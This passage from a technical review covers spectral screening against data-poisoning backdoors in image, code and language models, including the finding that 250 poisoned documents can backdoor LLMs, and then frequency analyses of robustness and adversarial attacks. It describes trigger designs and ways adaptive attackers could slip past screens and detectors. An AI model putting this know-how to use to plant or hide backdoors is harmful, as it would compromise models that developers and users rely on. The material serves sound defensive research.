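| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
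| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Two pixels, split | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, split | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |

In the third row, the 2018 method made things worse because it removed clean images and left the poison in place. Most of SPECTRE's advantage at low poisoning rates comes from the robust estimate. Of 125 one-pixel images, the same pipeline removed none without whitening, 51 when it whitened by the ordinary covariance, and 124 when it whitened by the robust covariance.

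SPECTRE did less well in an outside test. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) planted triggers in distilled datasets, which are small synthetic sets that stand in for large ones. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean data on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, but not on CIFAR-10, even though the testers specified which class to search.

### Choosing representations when there are no classes

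*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) adapted the 2018 method to networks that read the body of a function and predict its name. The triggers were dead code, which never runs and so doesn't change what the function does. A fixed trigger inserts the same line every time, such as a command to print "fail" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below zero. A grammatical trigger draws a different snippet each time from a set of rules. Training on the poisoned functions made the network answer "create entry", or put "new" in front of the correct name, when a trigger was present.

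Function names are sequences of words rather than class labels, so Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi screen the whole training set as one group. The poisoned examples are then a smaller share of the data being screened. For example, 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 are about 5% of one class but only 0.5% of the full dataset.

They also had to choose which vectors to screen. Their networks have an encoder, which turns the code into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the function's name one word at a time. One option is the encoder's output, which gives one vector per function. The other is the context vectors, the weighted mixtures of encoder vectors that the decoder uses for each word. Each function then has several vectors, and its score is the highest score among them.

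Neither choice was best everywhere. In a network that reads Java code as a plain string of tokens, with a fixed trigger and 1% poison, screening the encoder output caught 99.6% of the poisoned functions, and screening the context vectors caught none. In code2seq, which reads paths through the code's syntax tree, screening the encoder output caught only 17.6% at a 5% poisoning rate, and screening the context vectors caught 96.9%. Code2seq's encoder output is a plain average over all the paths, which probably dilutes the signal from the few that pass through the trigger.

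Dead code can also affect the representations in more than one direction, so Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi score each example on the top $k$ singular vectors together:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v_j\big)^2}.$$

They settled on $k = 10$. In several cases one vector caught few poisoned functions and ten caught many more, but adding vectors did not always help.

The representations can also come from a different model. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) screened the worked examples in a language model's prompt with a small sentence-embedding model. This takes little compute, but the embedding model never trained on the attacker's labels, so it lacks the strong response to the trigger that Tran and colleagues rely on.

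Some poisoning attacks use no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studied training data that pairs plain-language descriptions with code. The attacker keeps the description but replaces the safe code with a working, vulnerable version. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both failed to separate the poisoned pairs from clean ones in three code models. Both methods used representations from the encoder, which reads only the description, so a poisoned pair and its clean original gave them identical input. A scanner that searches the code for known weaknesses avoids this problem, but it also missed poisoned examples and flagged clean ones.

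### What better settings achieve on code models

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* systematically tests these choices. The task was to summarize Python functions, and the backdoor made the model describe a function as loading safely from disk. The study used fixed, grammatical and adaptive triggers. The adaptive ones, taken from *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), rename variables to fit each piece of code. Testing each trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10% gave nine scenarios. Each scenario was run with 28 settings, for 252 combinations in total: seven values of $k$ from 1 to 50, representations from one of two code models (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and removal of 10% or 15% of the data. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

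The usual setting, which follows Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, uses $k = 10$ and removes a fraction of the data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. The table shows attack success after screening and retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
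| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

The study reports that the usual setting is suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, with an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points. Attack success differs in only five rows of the table, so the sixth scenario must be a tie on that measure. The average improvement over those five is 50 points.

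A defender could not expect to match the right-hand column, because the study found each best setting by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger, which a defender wouldn't know. Choosing the best of many results also favours lucky ones, and the percentages are consistent with small test sets (4.29% is 3 out of 70).

The clearest pattern in $k$ appeared at the 1% poisoning rate, where attack success averaged 10.8% with ten or more singular vectors and 97.8% with three or fewer. We would expect this from the geometry, because a small amount of poison adds little variance, so its direction ranks lower among the singular vectors. The study also recommends small $k$ at high poisoning rates, but the evidence for that is weak. At 5% poisoning, attack success averaged 75.9% for small $k$ and 82.2% for large $k$, with margins of error above 10 points. At 10%, the averages were almost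 equal.

CodeBERT's representations worked better on average against fixed and grammatical triggers, while CodeT5's worked better against adaptive ones. With 5% adaptive poison, the screen tended to miss longer examples when it used CodeBERT (an average of 164 tokens, against 126 for those it caught) and shorter ones when it used CodeT5 (44 tokens, against 59). The screen therefore seems to respond partly to the length of the code.

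### Why recall is a poor guide

Retraining a model for every setting takes a lot of compute, so researchers often compare settings by recall, the share of the poison that the screen removes. Across the 252 combinations, recall had a rank correlation of only 0.311 with the defence's success, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The study instead proposes the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of the remaining data that is clean, which had a correlation of 0.761 with the defence's success.

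The reason becomes clearer if we write out how much poison remains. If the screen removes a share $q$ of the whole dataset and has recall $R$, the poisoned share of what is left is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-R)}{1-q}.$$

Recall does not account for ε or $q$. Suppose recall is 90% and the screen removes 15% of the data. The remaining data is then 0.12% poisoned if ε was 1%, but 1.2% poisoned if ε was 10%. Recall also rises when the defender deletes more data. Removing 15% of the data at random gives a recall of 15%, but the poisoned share of the remainder doesn't change.

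Even very high recall can leave enough poison to create a backdoor. In one of Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's tests on code2seq, the screen caught 96% of about 25,800 poisoned functions. The remaining 1,000 or so still produced a backdoor that worked 31.6% of the time.

NPV doesn't measure how well a backdoor works. At a 5% poisoning rate, the data remaining after screening with the best settings was 0.17% poisoned for the fixed trigger and 0.33% for the adaptive one. Attack success was 28% for the fixed trigger and zero for the adaptive one, so the cleaner dataset produced the stronger backdoor. A more serious limit is that computing NPV requires knowing which examples are poisoned. Researchers can use it to compare settings on attacks they planted themselves, but a defender with a suspect dataset can't calculate it.

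The study also includes a small test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, at the 1% poisoning rate only. Raising $k$ from 10 to 50 lowered attack success from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and from 100% to 50% for the grammatical one. The fixed trigger still worked every time. These figures are all multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been very few test cases. NPV was the same to four decimal places in the two grammatical runs, although the backdoor worked twice as often in one as in the other.

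### When the attacker needs only 250 documents

The number of poisoned documents in a large dataset may matter more than their percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, which taught the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents but not with 100.

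Those 250 documents supplied 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether backdoors from initial training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

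A constant number of documents is bad news for the spectral method, which needs the poison to make up a noticeable share of the data. Taking square roots in Tran and colleagues' lemma gives the shift that is sufficient for separation:

$$\|\Delta\| \ge \sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}.$$

For 250 poisoned examples in datasets of different sizes, this comes to:

| Examples in dataset | Poisoning rate | Sufficient shift |
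|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 11σ |
| 25,000 | 1% | 24σ |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 49σ |
| 250 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 2,450σ |

The largest model in the experiments would need about 1,940σ, if we treat its share of poisoned tokens as a share of documents.

The lemma's condition is stricter than necessary, but a less cautious calculation has the same problem. The poison adds a variance of roughly ε‖Δ‖², so when ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the shift must grow by a factor of 100 to have the same effect. In the two-dimensional example, the shift needed to turn the top vector towards the poison rises from about 8 at a 5% poisoning rate to about 1,700 at a rate of one in a million.

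Learned representations are unlikely to shift that far. The marked planes in the CIFAR-10 experiments were about 4σ from the real birds, so the shift would have to be nearly 500 times larger. Many language models also rescale their representations to a roughly constant length. Suppose each representation has 4,096 numbers and a length of 64, and their average is close to zero. Their variance then averages 1 per direction, so σ is at least 1, and no two group averages can be more than 128 apart. In that case, the lemma can't apply below a poisoning rate of about 0.04%. The limit is looser if all the representations share a large common component, but 128σ is far below 1,940σ.

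Whitening doesn't remove the dependence on ε, the fraction of the data that is poisoned, and a robust estimate needs more data as ε falls. In Hayase and colleagues' published tables of pixel and correct-label attacks, the smallest amount of poison was 62 images alongside 5,000 clean ones, or about 1.2%.

Screening small fine-tuning sets is therefore the more realistic use. A few hundred poisoned examples can still be 1% or more of such a set, and it is practical for the developer to train twice, once to get representations and again on the cleaned data. Doing the same for initial training would mean repeating the stage that uses the most compute. Even at 1%, the fixed trigger in Qwen2.5-Coder survived, so a small dataset doesn't guarantee success.

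### Screening fine-tuning data one example at a time

Computing a separate spectrum for each example avoids the dependence on ε. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with gradients. An example's gradient records how training on it would change each weight, and for a single layer it forms a matrix. *GradSentry* uses the matrix for the output layer, which turns the model's final representation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. To save time, it keeps only one-eighth of the matrix's rows and one-eighth of its columns.

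The method takes the top 16 singular values of this matrix and divides each by their sum to get shares $p_j$. It then computes the normalized entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j.$$

$H$ is 0 if only one singular value is nonzero and 1 if all 16 are equal. Four equal values and twelve zeros give 0.5. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples have higher entropy. They set the threshold in the gap between the two groups of scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear gap.

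They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets, four kinds of trigger and a default poisoning rate of 10%. It caught every poisoned example in the main tests, and attack success after training was 0% in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. On the WebQA dataset, it also discarded many clean examples. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned, and the reported score for a rare-word trigger was 71.5%. With perfect recall, this implies that only 56% of the flagged examples were poisoned and about 9% of the clean ones were lost.

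Their comparison includes several other defences:

- CUBE, which clusters hidden representations without using a spectrum, also stopped every attack. On WebQA with the same trigger, its F1 score implies that it discarded about 20% of the clean examples.
- GraCeFul transforms the gradients to the frequency domain before clustering them. It missed 11% of the poison in that test but lost almost no clean data, and the attack still failed.
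- ONION deletes words that make a sentence less predictable. It worked against some rare-word triggers but left attack success above 92% on every dataset when the trigger was a biblical writing style.
- CleanGen acts while the model is generating text. It kept attack success at or below 0.3%, but accuracy on one dataset, FreebaseQA, fell from 63% to 31% with the rare-word trigger.

So on these tests the spectral filters kept more clean data than CUBE, and did far less damage to accuracy than ONION or CleanGen.

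A simpler explanation for GradSentry's results may be that it detects answer length as much as poison. The output layer's gradient is a sum of rank-one pieces, one for each token that the model is trained to predict. If training covers only the answer, as is usual, then a six-token answer gives at most six non-zero singular values and an entropy of at most 0.65, so it could never cross the default threshold. Every attack in these tests added a phrase telling the user to click a link, which made the poisoned answers longer. A backdoor that replaced one short answer with another would be a harder test.

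*DUP*, by Hu, Ding and colleagues, screens inputs while the model is running instead of screening its training data. Its detector needs some examples known to be clean. It whitens each representation by the covariance of those examples and measures the distance from their average, using the three layers where classes separate best. It adds a spectral score computed from a matrix of the representation's changes from layer to layer. The score is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. DUP treats a high score as suspicious, whereas GradSentry looks for unusually even singular values, so there is no general rule about whether poison concentrates or flattens a spectrum.

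The combined detector had an average AUC of 0.98 on text classifiers, including two language models with about 3 billion parameters. A non-spectral method that counts neurons with abnormal activity scored 0.95, and STRIP, which perturbs the input and measures how the output changes, scored 0.53. But the poisoning rate was 20%, and with Llama-3.2-3B, the detector still accepted 32% of film reviews that contained a rare-word trigger.

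### Preference data and federated training

Developers also train models on preference data, in which people mark one of two answers as better. Souly and colleagues cite successful backdoor attacks on this stage of training. An attacker can poison an example by switching which answer is marked as better, without changing either answer. Representations of the text would then reveal only the trigger, so a spectral screen would also need some measure of which answer the example teaches the model to prefer.

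In federated training, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the updated weights to a central server, so the server cannot screen the data. In *SCRUB-FL*, each participant runs the spectral screen and activation clustering locally, then trains a small generator to imitate the suspicious examples. The server combines the generators and uses their output in further training to remove the backdoor from the finished model. On two image datasets, with up to 40% of participants malicious, the method cut attack success to as little as 3.88% and kept accuracy on ordinary images above 91%.

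Local screening can make the poison easier to find. If one participant holds 250 poisoned examples among 5,000, the local poisoning rate is 5%, even if the rate across all participants is 0.1%. But that participant may be the attacker. *SCRUB-FL* assumes that malicious participants poison their data but otherwise follow the procedure honestly, including when they report what their own poison looks like. An attacker who screens nothing and submits a harmless generator would violate that assumption.

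*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* puts the filter on the server and applies it to participants instead of individual examples. The relevant poisoning rate is therefore the share of malicious participants, which can be much higher than the share of poisoned examples. The server keeps a main model that learns from everyone, and repeatedly trains a second one from scratch using only the participants the filter classifies as benign. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, using SPECTRE as the filter prevents the second model from learning the backdoor.

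## Testing which image frequencies a classifier depends on

A classifier trained on clean data that labels 96% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly may still fail when a photograph is grainy or foggy, or when an attacker has altered it slightly to cause a mistake. Researchers disturb one frequency at a time and count the errors to find out what kind of image detail these failures involve.

### Making a Fourier heat map

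The usual version of this test comes from Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They call the result a Fourier heat map. The tester needs a classifier, some labelled test images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a noise strength $v$:

1. Choose a frequency $(i, j)$, meaning a wave that completes $i$ cycles down the image and $j$ cycles across it.
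2. Make an image $U_{i,j}$ that contains only this wave, scaled so that the squares of its values add up to 1.
3. Add the wave to every test image, $\tilde X = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$, where $r$ is +1 or −1 at random. Treat each colour channel separately.
4. Record the share of the altered images that the classifier gets wrong.
5. Repeat for every frequency, and colour in the error rates on a grid with the lowest frequency in the middle.

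A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, but most of them come in mirrored pairs, which leaves 514 distinct frequencies. With 1,000 test images, the full map requires about half a million runs of the classifier, which takes little compute for a small network. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used the whole validation set of 50,000 images and mapped only the central 63 × 63 frequencies, which still requires about 99 million runs.

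The noise is easy to see. On CIFAR-10 its strength was 4, which is a typical change of 0.125 per pixel, or 32 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

If the map shows few errors in the centre and many everywhere else, the classifier tolerates slow changes in brightness but not finer patterns. Yin and colleagues found this for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This may be partly because most of a photograph's content is at low frequencies, so a wave of fixed size is small relative to what is already there at low frequencies and large at high ones.

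The test needs only the classifier's outputs, so an outsider can run it. It's also convenient for comparing two versions of a model. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses heat maps to compare CIFAR-10 networks after different pruning methods have removed most of their weights.

### What filtering and input gradients measure instead

Filtering removes frequencies instead of adding noise to them. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images. The classifiers labelled more than 30% of images correctly when only blobs of colour remained, and about 50% when only fine detail remained, although people could barely see that detail. Low and high frequencies therefore both contain information a network can use.

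That experiment shows what a network can learn from filtered images. To see which frequencies an existing network uses, the tester has to filter only the test images. When Krishnamachari and colleagues did this with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, keeping only the frequencies within a distance of 5 from zero, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 18.6%. The network may have relied on the missing detail, or it may never have seen images that blurry, and this test doesn't show which.

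Krishnamachari and colleagues' main test uses the input gradient, the error's response to a slight change in each pixel. They prove that its Fourier transform gives the sensitivity to each frequency directly. An image $x$ is the inverse transform of its coefficients $x_f$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_f} L = \mathcal{F}(\nabla_x L),$$

where $L$ is the error and $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, scaled so that it preserves lengths. They square the amplitudes, add up those at each distance $k$ from zero frequency, and divide by the total to get the share $P_k$. For a row of four pixels with the gradient (1, 0, −1, 0), all the sensitivity would be to the wave that completes one cycle.

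This takes one extra pass through the network per image instead of testing hundreds of noisy copies, but it requires access to the weights. It also gives only each frequency's share of the network's sensitivity, so a fragile network and a sturdy one can have the same profile. A heat map shows how many mistakes each network makes. When Krishnamachari and colleagues ran both tests, the results agreed. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was most sensitive to medium and high frequencies, and their network for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, was most sensitive to lower ones.

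### Training on noise helps with grain and hurts in fog

Two common ways to make a classifier more robust are noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, and adversarial training, which uses training images that an algorithm has altered to make the network fail. Yin and colleagues tested both methods and AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image transformations during training. They used CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

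| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise (grain) | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

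Noise augmentation raised the network's average accuracy by more than five points, but it nearly tripled the number of foggy images the network misclassified and lowered accuracy on low-contrast images by 25 points.

The heat maps suggest that these results depend on which frequencies each kind of image change affects. Grain has much more high-frequency content than a photograph, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies. The two networks trained on altered images resisted high-frequency noise far better than the ordinary network did, but were slightly worse at resisting noise at the lowest frequencies. When Yin and colleagues limited strong random noise to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

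A more direct check built a filter into the front of the network. A low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, raised accuracy on glass blur to 87.7% and lowered accuracy on fog to 81.9%. A high-pass filter lowered accuracy on all 15 kinds of damage. The drop was 18 points on impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, but only two points on fog.

The trade-off also appears on larger images. Noise augmentation raised an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% but lowered its accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 47.4%. Krishnamachari and colleagues report a larger drop on 25 ImageNet classes, where adversarial training cut accuracy on foggy images from 44.6% to 13.7%.

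Training on low-frequency noise can make a classifier worse at handling fog, so robustness to fog depends on more than frequency. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The heat map improved at low frequencies, as expected, but accuracy on real fog fell at every severity, from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest fog.

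Fog and fog noise have the same strength at each frequency, but the waves in real fog line up to form a smooth haze, while those in the noise are independent. A heat map shows the effect of one wave at a time, so it can't detect this difference. Another possible reason, according to Yin and colleagues, is that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy but can't ignore low ones, because they contain most of the image's content.

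The network trained with AutoAugment did better than the ordinarily trained one on 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, all except pixelation. Its heat map still showed some frequencies where it did worse, so varied training made the weak spots smaller without removing them.

### Are adversarial examples a high-frequency phenomenon?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model fail. The usual method for making one from an image is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the model's error, and after each step it trims any changes that exceed a fixed limit. With a limit of 8/255, no pixel value may move by more than 8 on the scale of 0 to 255.

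Adversarial changes to an image look like faint grain, and early tests found that blurring or JPEG compression often undid them. Many researchers concluded that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise. Yin and colleagues found evidence for this on CIFAR-10, where attacks on an ordinary network spread their changes about evenly over all frequencies. The changes therefore have much more high-frequency content than a photograph does.

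Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, passed attacked images through a low-pass filter and gradually let in higher frequencies. They first tested convolutional networks, which classify images by sliding small filters across them. With only the lowest frequencies present, the networks did about equally badly on attacked and clean images. As higher frequencies returned, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. The attack was evidently in the medium and high frequencies.

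But even on CIFAR-10, this holds only for networks trained in the ordinary way. When Yin and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, the changes to the images were mostly at low frequencies, where photographs also have most of their energy.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the dataset matters most in determining which frequencies a classifier depends on. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that JPEG also uses, and sorted its 64 frequencies from low to high. They measured which frequencies in an attack most affected the model's output, and ran attacks limited to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against ordinary networks and low-frequency attacks worked best against adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and its smaller version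 TinyImageNet, low and medium frequencies mattered most under both kinds of training.

Training networks on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies missing reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The difference between datasets remained with another architecture and with smaller ImageNet images, so image size alone doesn't explain it.

One weakness is that Maiya and colleagues' main attacks are not strictly limited to the frequency ranges they are named for. The last step keeps only the sign of each pixel's change, which moves some low-frequency content into higher frequencies. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found the same pattern in the gradients for a type of attack without this problem.

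Attacks confined to low frequencies also challenge the high-frequency view. Maiya and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker in which such attacks had a high success rate against adversarially trained models. However, low-frequency attacks often need larger perturbations to fool ordinary models. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, limited the size of each Fourier coefficient in an attack. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, attacks that could use any frequency, or only high ones, succeeded with a limit of 8/255, but a low-frequency attack failed until they raised the limit to 50/255.

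*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into comparable vectors. A low-frequency attack needed a perturbation budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack with 2/255, and the low-frequency attack left visible ripples in the picture. Maiya and colleagues, by contrast, report that people couldn't see low-frequency changes in larger images.

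Some of this disagreement may come from different definitions of "low". If Maiya and colleagues apply their transform in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as JPEG does, their slowest wave completes 14 cycles across a 224-pixel-wide image, and their lowest quarter of frequencies extends past 50 cycles. Nie and colleagues give 0–30 as an example of a low band. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* counts 145 of CIFAR-10's 1,024 coefficients as low and the rest as high. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) uses four bands and notes that much of what earlier work called high frequency falls into its middle bands.

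Krishnamachari and colleagues offer the most convincing explanation of the mixed results, which is that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the model being attacked. PGD follows the model's gradient, so its changes should appear at the frequencies the model is most sensitive to. In their tests, the spectrum of the attack closely matched the spectrum of the gradient across datasets and training methods. When they trained a network to be sensitive mainly to medium frequencies, the attacks moved to medium frequencies.

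Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, learned two frequency masks for each CIFAR-10 image. The first kept only the frequencies the network needed to classify the image correctly. The second, learned for the attacked version of the image, kept only the frequencies the attack needed to succeed. The average cosine similarity between the two masks was 0.49, where 1 means they point in the same direction, with a standard deviation of about 0.27. The frequencies a network needs and the ones an attack uses therefore overlap only partly, and the overlap varies a lot between images.

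### Defences based on frequency

How to test a defence depends on where it acts. If the defence only changes how the network learns its weights, an attack that uses the trained network's gradients already takes it into account. If the defence adds a filter or a detector, the attack must include that part too, or the test shows only that the defence stops attackers who don't know about it.

**Filtering.** Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that removing medium and high frequencies can make convolutional networks less vulnerable. Their best accuracy under attack, about 40%, is still far below normal accuracy, and the attacks were designed without the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can look for changes that pass through it. Yin and colleagues expected this to be easy because their ordinary network was fragile at all but the very lowest frequencies. They also say that several earlier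 defences based on removing high frequencies were unsuccessful.

**Gradient regularisation.** This method adds a penalty during training that pushes the input gradient towards chosen frequencies. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, measure what they call Jacobian frequency bias (the Jacobian here is the input gradient). For gradient amplitudes $M_1, \dots, M_l$, ordered from low to high frequency, the one-dimensional version is

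$$B = \prod_{i=1}^{l} M_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where the exponents $\alpha_i$ fall evenly from 1 to −1. With three frequencies this is simply $M_1/M_3$. Training rewards a high $B$, and because the exponents add up to zero, the network can't raise it by making the whole gradient larger.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 48.7% to 54.3% and left accuracy on clean images unchanged. Accuracy under PGD attack was zero with or without the penalty.

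Chan and colleagues then combined the penalty with single-step adversarial training, which takes less computation than the multi-step version because it makes each altered image in one step. Without the penalty, the network classified 85% of images correctly under single-step attacks but almost none under 50-step PGD attacks. With the penalty, accuracy was 46.3% under PGD and 43.2% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four stronger attacks. Multi-step adversarial training reached 49.6% and 46.6%.

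The gain is real, but frequency may not be the cause. GradAlign, a penalty that doesn't target frequencies, prevents the same failure and reached 43.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The frequency penalty was also much less reliable on SVHN, where its accuracy under PGD averaged 19.6% and varied widely between runs. GradAlign averaged 46.6% there, with little variation.

Krishnamachari and colleagues used their own penalty to counter ordinary image damage. Spreading the classifier's sensitivity over all frequencies raised accuracy on their ImageNet classes from 84.6% to 88.5%, and on foggy pictures from 44.6% to 59.7%. Favouring low frequencies on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on very blurry images from 18.6% to 78.3%, but lowered it on clean images from 94.9% to 87.1%. The penalty is better seen as a way to prepare for a known kind of damage than as protection from attackers, because attacks shifted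 to the frequencies it favoured.

**Frequency-aware adversarial training.** Adversarial training biases classifiers toward low frequencies. To try to correct this, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, add a small module near the start of the network. It separates high-frequency features from the rest, processes them further and puts them back. The module raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 51.7% to 53.8%.

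To check that the module wasn't merely hiding the gradient from the attacker, Zhang and colleagues also used attacks built on other networks. One of these, a frequency-domain attack, cut accuracy to 44.6% without the module and 45.9% with it. These figures are oddly low, since an attack without access to the weights shouldn't do more damage than AutoAttack with full access and the same budget. Either the two tests differed in some other way, or AutoAttack overestimated both networks' robustness.

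Changing how an attack is limited can matter much more than a two-point gain in accuracy. Faghri and colleagues attacked leading CIFAR-10 defences from the public RobustBench ranking, limiting the change to each Fourier coefficient instead of each pixel. At a limit of 20/255, every model's accuracy was close to zero. The attack was also larger overall, because it allows a typical pixel change of up to 20/255, while many of the defences were trained for 8/255.

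**Detecting attacked inputs.** Nie and colleagues use frequency to decide whether to trust an image. They found that CLIP's vector for an ordinary picture changes gradually as a filter removes fine detail, while its vector for an attacked picture changes abruptly. Random noise of up to 4/255 made little difference. Their detector therefore blurs each image and calculates

$$C(x) = \cos\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\text{low}})\big),$$

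the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the original and the blurred copy. If the similarity is below a threshold, the system treats the image as attacked. It then adjusts the pixels to move the vector towards the blurred copy's and away from the original's. The blurred copy alone would lack detail that CLIP needs to recognise many objects.

Across 16 datasets, this defence beat the best earlier ones by an average of 6.9% under PGD and 18.1% under the PGD variant in AutoAttack. An adaptive attacker would try to change the answer while keeping $C(x)$ high. The simplest way is to use low frequencies, which survive the blur. The measurements on CLIP suggest that this would take about eight times the perturbation budget and leave ripples that a person might notice, but that wouldn't protect an automated system with no human viewer. Detectors of attacked inputs also have a poor record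 in general. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them in one 2017 paper.

**Detecting image triggers.** The same idea could help detect a backdoor trigger in an image. A single altered pixel has a flat spectrum, like the sequence (1, 0, 0, 0), while a photograph has little content at high frequencies. A small, sharp mark therefore causes the largest proportional increase at high frequencies. A detector can look for this excess without knowing the trigger or examining the model's representations.

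However, the signal is weak for the smallest triggers. Changing one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by half the brightness range adds only about 0.016 to each coefficient, if the transform preserves lengths. A larger patch with hard edges would be easier to find. An adaptive attacker can also avoid the excess by using a slow wave as the trigger, and tests by Hayase and colleagues showed that wave triggers work. A natural-looking trigger such as a hat would be even harder to find, since its frequencies are those of any other object in a photograph.

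### Does learning slow functions first make a network robust?

Rahaman and colleagues measured a spectral bias in networks, which fit slowly varying functions first. This bias seems like it should help against adversarial examples, since a function that changes slowly should give similar answers for similar images.

With one input, the argument works. The function sin(kx) changes sign every π/k, so a lower frequency leaves more room between an input and the nearest change of answer. With thousands of inputs, it can fail completely. Take a linear function, about as slowly varying as a function can be, that multiplies each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Random changes of 8/255 typically move the total by about 0.02. If an attacker chooses the direction of every change to match the weights, the total moves by

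$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

The function is smooth, but many tiny changes add up. A bias toward slowly varying functions therefore doesn't protect a network by itself, which fits the finding that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have zero accuracy under PGD attacks.

It also doesn't determine which image frequencies an attack will use, because the weights in this example could form a fine checkerboard or a single broad gradient.

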